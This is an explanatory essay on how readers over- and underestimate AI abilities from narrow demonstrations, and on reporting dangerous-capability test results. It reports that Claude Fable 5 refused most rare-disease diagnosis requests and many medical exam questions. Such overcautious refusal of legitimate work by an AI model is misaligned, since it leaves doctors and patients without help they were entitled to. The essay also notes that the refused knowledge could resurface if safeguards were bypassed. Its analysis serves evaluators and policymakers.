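# How people infer general competence from narrow AI demonstrations, and how to report dangerous capabilities so that they are read correctly

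## What a demonstration shows and what readers take from it

People learn what AI systems can do mostly from demonstrations. A demonstration is any observed performance by a system on a particular task, from a staged demo to a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). Readers usually want to know what else the system can do, so they infer a general ability from a narrow one, and they often get it wrong. These mistakes matter most for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because companies and governments base their precautions partly on published test results.

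Two papers from July 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) tested it on 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Of the questions it answered, it got 96.6% right. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) tested it on 85 visual puzzles, such as following a tangled rope or counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Fable 5 solved three of them (3.5%), while three human participants averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle.

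Someone who has seen only the exam result may assume the model is like a good doctor and expect it to read a chest scan as well as it answers questions about one. A reader who knows the model failed the rope puzzle may instead dismiss the exam score as memorized text and decide that a system that can't follow a rope poses no threat.

Both inferences go too far. When Zhang and colleagues let Fable 5 write and run its own image-processing code, it solved 43 of the puzzles (50.6%), though it took about 14 minutes on each. The model also refused 222 of the medical questions, and if those count as errors, its exam score drops to 79.7%, below two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.

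Later models are just as uneven, a property that researchers call jaggedness. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved only 27.5% of its counting questions, even with three tries at each, and that this was the best result among eight models. Three people had independently answered every question correctly. But the team had removed questions that models already handled well, so 27.5% is not the model's success rate at counting in general.

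### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have distinguished competence from performance since 1965, when the linguist Noam Chomsky separated what a speaker knows of a language (competence) from what the speaker does with it on a given occasion (performance). The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), which gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". That speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" and merely slipped, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

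An experimenter can tell such cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, which require no motor control, the babies stared longer at objects floating without support, which showed that they did know about gravity. Chimpanzees don't speak English either, and their vocal tract might be the obstacle, so researchers raised one among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, a real lack of competence is much more likely. Firestone calls comparisons that make these allowances "species-fair" and argues that researchers comparing people with machines had mostly neglected to make them.

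"Knowledge" is an awkward word to apply to a machine, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses "performance" and "competence" instead. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, and a competent student who panics can still perform badly.

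For AI systems, the equivalents of panic are mundane. A test may demand a skill unrelated to the one under study. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter-string puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string changes and must change another the same way. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, and some researchers concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did poorly without running code. The testing software can also affect the score. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported the model's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of acting in unfamiliar environments, under the benchmark's standard set-up. With OpenAI's own set-up, which changed two settings, the model scored 99.9%.

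Sometimes the test is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which had flaws such as incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the supposed model failures the experts examined.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models, because their behaviour directly reflects their competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) relates his argument that a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, whereas "further time and resources are of no use" to a model. That has not held up as a general claim. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model went from failure to success on hard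 mathematics and science problems once it could generate more reasoning before it answered. But the claim does seem to hold for some tasks. On unaided visual search, Zhang and colleagues spent 31 times as much per puzzle on Fable 5's reasoning and got no improvement, which suggests that the model's failures there reflect a lack of competence.

Success can mislead just as badly. A model may have met the test questions in its training data, or may lean on a shortcut that works only for familiar material. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely piece of English, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Anyone who had tried it only on ordinary sentences would have credited it with more skill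 at deciphering than it had. (Newer reasoning models do much better, but the effect has not vanished.)

OpenAI had the same worry about its hacking tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have read about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a version of the test using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. The lower score doesn't mean the model is harmless. Its predecessor scored 5.5% on the same recent flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

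Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to a system without adequate grounds. Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error of judging a system by human standards without good reason, and refusing to recognise a competence because it differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf separate two forms of this bias: assuming that a failed test always means a missing ability, and dismissing a successful method because people don't work that way. They suggest asking how general the method is. A giant table of memorised sums is not competence at addition, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a general procedure for adding is competence, even if it differs greatly from ours. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which he calls "anthropofabulation".

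Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers use the performance/competence distinction almost entirely to cast doubt on successes rather than to excuse failures. That criticism seems fair, but someone determined enough can find an excuse for any failure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) has the right remedy, which is to require separate evidence for any claim that an obstacle hid an ability.

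Anthropomorphism and anthropocentric bias can each lead people to overrate or underrate a machine. In people, the ability to pass a medical exam and the ability to follow a rope go together. A reader who expects the same of a model will overrate it after seeing it pass the exam and underrate it after seeing it fail to follow the rope. The assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI is called human projection, and researchers have measured it in experiments.

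### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm. As *FUSE* (2026) recounts, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks, and Phuong and colleagues turned it into concrete tests, including tests of whether a model could hack or spread copies of itself. Many leading developers have since committed to running such tests regularly. They publish the results in capability reports, known as system cards or model reports, and outside evaluators publish capability reports of their own. An evaluator hopes to show either that the model has a capability (ruling it in) or that the model lacks it (ruling it out). Ruling a capability out is much harder, and everything above about failures applies to it.

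Evaluators use a few main methods, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. Question sets are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they measure only what a model can state, not what anyone could do with that information. Agent tasks have the model carry out many steps by itself in a simulated environment, such as a practice computer network. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), these exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could have found through ordinary web search.

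Uplift trials supply that comparison. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Researchers typically assign participants at random, give one group the model and leave the other with ordinary tools such as internet search. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a task with search alone and 42 of 100 complete it with the model as well. The uplift is 12 percentage points, and a report that gave only the 42 would not show how much the model helped. These trials come closest to answering the real question, but they don't settle it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and that people who rely on the trials often don't know where those choices stop the findings from generalising.

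Results lead to action through thresholds, which are levels of capability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger precautions. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. Experts had found that the model, with its production safeguards off, could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened browsers. OpenAI therefore strengthened its monitoring and set the launched model to refuse advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept attack. Evidence of capability comes in degrees, but a threshold requires a yes or no, so a modest misreading near the threshold can change the decision.

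The people who make that decision are only some of the readers. Managers at the developer read the results to choose safeguards and a release date, often under heavy commercial pressure to move quickly. Officials, including staff at government AI safety and security institutes, read them to judge whether a company's claims are justified and what to prepare for. Journalists condense a long technical document into a headline and a few paragraphs, which are all that most of the public will see. Conditions such as "of the questions it answered" are easy to lose when the document is shortened.

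### Overreading and underreading

Overreading means crediting a system with more ability, or more danger, than the result supports. Underreading means crediting it with less.

Overreading danger leads to false alarms and to precautions that hinder legitimate users without protecting anyone. Okonkwo and colleagues give some idea of how much help users can lose. They asked Fable 5 to suggest diagnoses from lists of symptoms in rare-disease cases, and it refused 1,115 of 1,122, many of them severe metabolic disorders in small children. Two earlier Claude models refused none. The study does not link the refusals to a misread test, and broad filters may be justified for a model with real biological ability. But if someone had added such filters because of an overread result, doctors would have lost this help with no gain in safety. OpenAI similarly concedes that its extra checks on GPT-6 Astra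 can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. False alarms also give officials who acted on them a reason to discount the next warning, which may be sound.

Readers who underestimate a model's capability may fail to put a needed safeguard in place. Imagine an official who saw only Fable 5's 79.7% on the medical questions and concluded that it knew less medicine than its predecessors. On the questions it answered, it did at least as well as they did. Its lower score was not due to skipping hard questions, since 83% of its misses, including refusals, were questions that all three comparison models got right. The refusals hid the model's knowledge without removing it, so the knowledge would still be there if someone later found a way around them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about developers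 who publish results only for models with safeguards already on. They also point out that releasing a model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, is often irreversible.

Evaluators should report the probability they estimate and leave any lean towards caution to the people deciding what to do. That lean is right for some decisions, since a company can loosen a filter later but can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A safety team may sensibly act on a one-in-five chance that a model could help with a weapon, but it can weigh that chance against the downsides of acting only if evaluators report it as one in five instead of rounding it to a yes or a no.

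## How people generalise from one success or failure

Human projection usually comes with a second assumption, that whoever does well at one task will tend to do well at related ones. Both assumptions work well for judging a new colleague. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned them into a small mathematical model and tested it in experiments. The model shows why one silly-looking mistake can damage a machine's reputation so badly.

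### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux took the assumption about related tasks from the theory behind standardised school tests. They assume that each agent, whether a person or an AI, has a single level of ability within a domain such as mathematics, and that each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Their argument depends most on a further condition, that an observer learns more about ability from a success when the task was hard, and more from a failure when the task was easy.

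For example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent is equally likely to have high or low ability. A high-ability agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A low-ability agent solves 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. Before seeing the agent attempt anything, an observer should give it a (0.5 × 0.60) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 35% chance of solving a hard task.

Now the agent fails an easy task. A high-ability agent fails easy tasks 5% of the time and a low-ability agent 40% of the time, so the failure is eight times as likely to come from low ability. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance of high ability is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. The predicted chance of success on a hard task falls by more than half, to (0.11 × 0.60) + (0.89 × 0.10), or about 16%.

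The same calculation covers the other cases:

| What the observer sees | Chance of high ability | Predicted success on a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy task | 11% | 16% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% | 25% |
| Success on an easy task | 61% | 41% |
| Success on a hard task | 86% | 53% |

Seeing a success on a hard task also raises people's predictions of success on easy tasks, from 78% to 90%. For example, a reader who sees a model solve very difficult mathematics problems might conclude that it can surely count the objects in a photograph.

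The arithmetic is fine as long as the "easy" task really is easy for the agent. Projection changes how hard the task seems. Dreyfuss and Raux write this perceived difficulty as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the observer judges the AI by what is hard for the AI, and at 1, exactly as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that the observer has only a vague impression of which tasks are hard for the AI and so starts from what is hard for people. λ increases as that impression gets vaguer.

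Suppose the two kinds of task are actually equally hard for the AI, so that a high-ability AI solves 90% of either kind and a low-ability AI solves 70%. An observer who knew this would start by expecting success 80% of the time. After one failure, the observer's estimated chance that the AI has high ability would fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%, but the predicted success rate would fall by only 5 percentage points, to 75%. An observer who projected human difficulty onto the AI moved 19 points after the same failure, and had started out far too pessimistic about the hard tasks.

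### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict their difficulty for a machine. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth-grade to high-school level. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. People solved about 95% of the easiest tenth of the problems and about 21% of the hardest tenth. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% overall and failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty.

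Then 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. Neither group knew about the other. Everyone tried each problem first, which gave them a sense of its difficulty, and they earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

Participants expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. For a person, those expectations ran from about 85% down to 30%. Averaged over all the problems, the expectation for ChatGPT was 80%, which is almost exactly right. But people expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones, so their beliefs were nearly useless for predicting which problems it would solve. They explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while beliefs about people explained 39% of the variation in theirs. (The comparison is a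 little unfair, since the human results were averages over dozens of people and ChatGPT had a single attempt at each problem.)

As problems got harder, participants' expectations fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Participants may have projected only partly, or they may have projected fully but rated ChatGPT's ability very highly. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, and found that their expectations of people fell almost as steeply as expectations of ChatGPT did. This suggests that many participants thought of ChatGPT as a very good mathematics student.

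The second half of the experiment tested how people learn from a single result. Participants gave their expectation for one hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and then revised their expectation. In regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, and a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

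Both differences are in the direction the ability model predicts, but the one for failures is small. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between problems that look alike. If so, a result on a hard problem would have affected predictions more, because the problem to be predicted was always hard. That would exaggerate the effect for successes and shrink it for failures. The experiment is therefore better evidence that impressive successes persuade people than that silly mistakes put them off.

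Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system needs some basis for predicting what it can do, and how hard tasks are for people is a familiar one. Learning about each task separately would avoid the error but take far longer. Projection does more harm the less the system's pattern of strengths resembles a person's.

### All or nothing

A person who projects fully also has trouble using an AI for some tasks and not others. For example, a manager might give an AI the hard half of her firm's work, find that it does better than her staff, and conclude that it has more ability than they do. In a model with only one kind of ability, the more able agent is better at everything, so she gives it the easy half too. If it had done worse than her staff on the hard work, she would have stopped using it altogether.

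Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, for someone who projects fully, partial adoption is never stable, even when it is the best policy. A policy is stable if it makes sense given the person's beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results she sees as well as her model allows. Never using the AI is always stable, because a manager who doesn't use it sees no results that could correct a low opinion. Using it for everything is stable as long as its combined record is good enough, even if her staff would do one half of the work better.

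In the matching experiment, participants played the manager. In each round, they saw a mathematics problem, gave it to either a person or an AI, and saw whether their choice solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After 60 rounds, participants made a final choice for ten more problems of each kind.

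Half the participants met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. The other half met an unnamed "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. At the end, 34% of participants with Morgan handed over both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15% of those with the black box. Fewer participants found the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). The human-like presentation led more people to read too much into the AI's success on hard problems, even after they had watched dozens of results.

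The sample was only 117 people, so 34% and 15% come to about 20 people and 9. This was also the second attempt at the experiment. In the first, with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not help people find the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of those participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The change was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the data. The fall in full adoption is the safer result because it appeared in both samples.

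The black box lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, from 89% to 75% on easy problems and from 79% to 63% on hard ones. This doesn't seem to explain the difference in full adoption, which barely changed when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for initial expectations. In the first sample, people who thought well of Morgan on easy problems also tended to think well of it on hard ones, but by the end of the session that link had almost disappeared for the black box. This suggests that the plainer description made people less inclined to infer one ability from another, which is a reason for evaluators to be careful about how they describe a model.

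### Strange mistakes

Mathematics problems have a clear measure of difficulty, but most requests to a chatbot don't. For those requests, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at how strange a mistake seems. Listeners forgive a person who misunderstands a question in a reasonable way, but they start to doubt a person's general competence after a bizarre answer.

The researchers used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, to test whether people extend this to machines. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that the site's staff have checked, rather than writing its own, so when it makes a mistake, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. One user asked which car seat was best and got advice on where in the car to install one. Another asked the same thing and got advice on brands of baby food, which was also useless but much odder.

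Dreyfuss and Raux collected five such pairs from real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much less reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed three helpful conversations followed by two useless ones to 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Half the participants saw the more reasonable mistakes, and half saw the less reasonable ones.

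Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the odd mistakes. They were also less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles (39%, compared with 49% of the other group). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group. Those percentages represent roughly 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

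Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which parents rated as helpful most of the time. It had made both kinds of mistake, so the odd ones were no sign of a worse system, though participants could hardly have known that. Confusing car seats with baby food would be a real warning sign in a person, but a program that matches texts by a numerical measure of similarity may make the same mistake only because two sentences about the "best brand" score as similar.

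### How far one result spreads

The ability model gives an agent one ability per domain, but it does not specify how broad people think a domain is. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured this directly. It used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

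For most randomly paired questions, learning how a model answered one did not change anyone's expectations about the other. For example, learning that a model knows about a television sitcom did not change what people expected of its arithmetic. People generalise selectively, where they see a connection, and they do so consistently enough that a small language model, BERT, could learn to predict which pairs would change their beliefs.

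People generalised more from wrong answers than from right ones. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate how often people would revise their beliefs across 10,000 random pairs of questions, and the average predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of their examples, when a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, people become little more confident that it can answer a difficult chemistry question, but if it gets the colour question wrong, they are more likely to change their minds about the chemistry. The first two columns of the table above show this pattern. Both percentages are probably too high, because the researchers deliberately collected extra examples of pairs that change beliefs, and BERT was trained on those.

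People may also draw wider conclusions about machines than about each other. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was another person for some participants and an AI for others. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate in each topic as the human partners, so any difference in how participants judged the two had to come mainly from the participants.

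Participants who never saw their partner's results expected an AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person by only 0.8. The other two-thirds or so saw their partner's score after every set. Their estimates quickly became more accurate over the first few sets, then mostly levelled off. By the end they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 questions higher than an equally strong human one.

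Participants also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at others. If they thought it was good on cities, they tended to think it was good on art history too. They made this link much more strongly for an AI than for a human partner, although the actual link between abilities was about as strong for both. They did distinguish between topics to some extent, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the partner's overall average, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary, so they underestimated the AI in its best topics and overestimated it in its worst.

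Kelly and colleagues found that people treat an AI as more uniform than a person. This is compatible with human projection, Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people treat an AI like a person, because the two experiments measured different beliefs. People can use human experience to rank tasks from easy to hard for an AI and still believe it is unusually good at a wide range of them. That belief also fits the high average expectations in the mathematics experiment.

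### Why a stronger model can mislead more

A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still do worse in practice if people misjudge where to use it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users soon learn the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. They see the second model handle multivariable calculus and trust it with all three subjects, so if the questions are split evenly among them, a third of its answers are wrong.

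The researchers tested eight real models, from small open models to GPT-4, to see whether they have this problem. They used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer, then scored each model on how well its actual answers matched those expectations. They also varied how much mistakes mattered. With low stakes, a user relies on the model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right. With high stakes, the user wants to be 99% sure, and the score penalises misplaced confidence more heavily.

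With low stakes, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569, while Alpaca scored lowest at 0.466. With high stakes, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379 and Alpaca highest at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence, because they get so much right that people expect them to succeed on questions they still get wrong.

The reversal in the data is very small. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it failed. A gap of 0.013 means people were only a percentage point or two more confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed than in Alpaca on those Alpaca failed. These confidence levels are BERT's estimates of what people would think, tested on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Some of the effect would appear with any accurate model whose few mistakes are hard to foresee,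 since each correct answer raises people's expectations for the other questions.

The reasoning behind the ranking matters more than the ranking itself, and it applies to capability reports. Readers quickly see where a weak model fails, but a strong model succeeds so often that they have little evidence for guessing where it will fail. If a defender wants to rely on a strong model to find software flaws, nobody will check for the failures that remain.

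### Slow to change their minds

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people are slow to revise their conclusions about an AI, although the evidence so far suggests they are quick to draw them. In the experiment, 240 people worked with one AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

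Participants carried some of their confidence in the AI from one job to the next. Someone who ended one job with 10 points more confidence began the next with 3 to 4 points more, depending on the statistical method. Participants were also more willing to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate.

A system's performance on one task can be real evidence about its performance on another, so Biswas and colleagues' treatment of any carry-over as a departure from rational learning is too strict as a general rule. Within their experiment, though, good grammar results would not have been reliable evidence about travel planning, because the researchers set the accuracy for each task separately.

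They also measured how far people moved after each answer. Before each job, participants said what they would believe after seeing one correct answer and what they would believe after seeing one wrong one. Those replies show how firmly someone holds the starting belief, and the researchers expressed this firmness as a number of imaginary past observations, *n*. After the *t*-th answer, the correct Bayesian change is

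(outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*)

where the outcome is 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. Take someone who starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier answers. One wrong answer should lower it by 70 / (9 + 1) = 7 points, to 63%. The participants moved in the right direction, but on average only 0.52 times as far as they should have. This person would stop at about 66%. Since the yardstick came from the participants' own replies, they were moving less than they themselves had said they would.

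That figure comes from the 3,430 changes of belief that passed the strictest checks on those replies. Looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 changes, gave values between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result doesn't depend much on how strict the checks are.

People can react strongly to a telling mistake and still learn too slowly, partly because Dreyfuss and Raux compared one kind of mistake with another, while Biswas and colleagues compared the average reaction with an ideal one. Someone who always changes their estimate half as much as the ability model implies will still react about twice as much to failure on an easy task as to failure on a hard one.

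In the worked example, a person who updates too slowly can still judge the AI too harshly if they assume that the same tasks are hard for it as for humans. The observer who made this assumption lowered their prediction by 19 points after the AI failed a task that is easy for humans. An observer who makes the same assumption but updates only half as much would still lower it by about 10 points. The correct drop was 5 points, because the tasks were equally hard for the AI.

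The formula that Biswas and colleagues used also treats all wrong answers alike, counting both a bizarre mistake and an understandable one as zero. If participants reacted strongly to a few mistakes and ignored the rest, the average could still be half. Vafa and colleagues found that most results change nobody's mind, while some readily change people's minds. This makes such a pattern plausible, but the 2026 experiment did not test for it.

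One striking result in a report can greatly change what a reader believes about a model, and the ordinary results that should correct that belief then do so only slowly. The reader may also apply the same belief to the next capability in the report.

### Findings that may outlast the models

Almost every AI system in these experiments is obsolete, including the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, the open models that Vafa and colleagues compared, and the even older trivia partners in the Kelly experiment. GPT-4 could already solve nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's 414 problems when they wrote their paper. These studies are therefore not good evidence of what AI can or can't do now. The ranking of models by how well they matched people's expectations is the most outdated result, because it depended on which questions those particular models got wrong.

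The findings about what people inferred from a result are likely to stay valid longer, because those inferences depended mostly on assumptions people already held. People ranked tasks by human difficulty before they had seen ChatGPT attempt any of the problems. The Biswas experiment used scripted answers, so its findings don't depend on a model that could become outdated.

People also change. Only about a quarter of those who predicted ChatGPT's results in 2023 said they had ever interacted with AI. Regular users may have learned where models go wrong, and Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating such measurements over time for that reason. Practice within the experiments had limited benefit. After sixty rounds with feedback, a third of Morgan's users still handed everything to the AI, and feedback on 15 sets of trivia did not teach people an AI's strengths and weaknesses. But these participants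 practised for an hour or less, so the results may not apply to people who have used AI daily for years.

The Biswas experiment, the most recent of the four, suggests that people still carry beliefs from one task to the next. It does not retest human projection, because the researchers did not compare mistakes on tasks that people find easy with mistakes on tasks they find hard. Repeating the mathematics experiment unchanged would teach us little, since a current model would make too few mistakes for participants to react to. A useful repeat would combine problems that the model can solve but most people can't with tasks like the rope puzzles, which most people can solve but the model can't.

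## When the inference is justified: how far AI abilities go together

It is sometimes reasonable to expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. Models that score highly on one benchmark tend to score highly on others, and this tendency is stronger among language models than among people. It justifies some guesses about what else a model can do, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will succeed at any particular task.

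### One factor behind most scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other fields rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

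If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on the other about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing both benchmarks from the same field raises the figure only from about 75% to about 80%.

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this with a general factor, a single number for each person, chosen to account for as much of the variation in test scores as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did the same calculation for 591 models on 12 tests and found that the general factor accounted for 66%. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73,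 compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

The choice of tests explains some of that difference. All 12 AI tests were text tests, and none measured spatial ability, which a full human battery would include. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60. Many of the AI tests were also very long, which makes scores less noisy and correlations higher. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

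Many of the 591 models may also be closely related. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, but Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn in *AI Cartography* (2026) that public leaderboards consist largely of modified copies of a few base models. Counting the copies as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

### What one number misses

The general factor is weaker when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a set of tests that included video questions, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The first component, which is much the same as a general factor, accounted for about half the variation in scores. Even that may be too high, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which makes the data look tidier.

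A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models high on it were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and attributed it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Such profiles can change quickly. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026.

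Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models, testing how well each predicted held-back answers. Predictions based on a single general factor gave a right answer a higher chance of being correct than a wrong answer 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%, the best overall result. So a model's score on a benchmark reflects both a general ability and something particular to that benchmark. The two don't always improve together, since the team found that progress on one benchmark can accompany a decline on another.

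Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure anything that academic tests miss. The data, from a July 2026 leaderboard, were the scores of 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were the "economic" ones, covering professional tasks, coding in a terminal and customer service with tools.

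Zhu ran two tests, and their results conflicted. In the structural test, the economic benchmarks no longer formed a group of their own once Zhu allowed for release dates and for what all 12 benchmarks share. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a summary with three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, but the simple average did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

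Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests' different thresholds. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can distinguish a second factor from noise only if that factor is large, whereas the predictive test can detect a small gain. For readers of capability reports, the 77% matters more than the disagreement, because it means one average captures most of the difference between these models, even on tests of professional work. But the 11 benchmarks always included the other three economic ones, so Zhu never predicted performance on a wholly unfamiliar kind of task.

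### Ranking is not level

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on task A, and 5%, 10% and 15% on task B. The scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated, but the best model fails task B 85% of the time.

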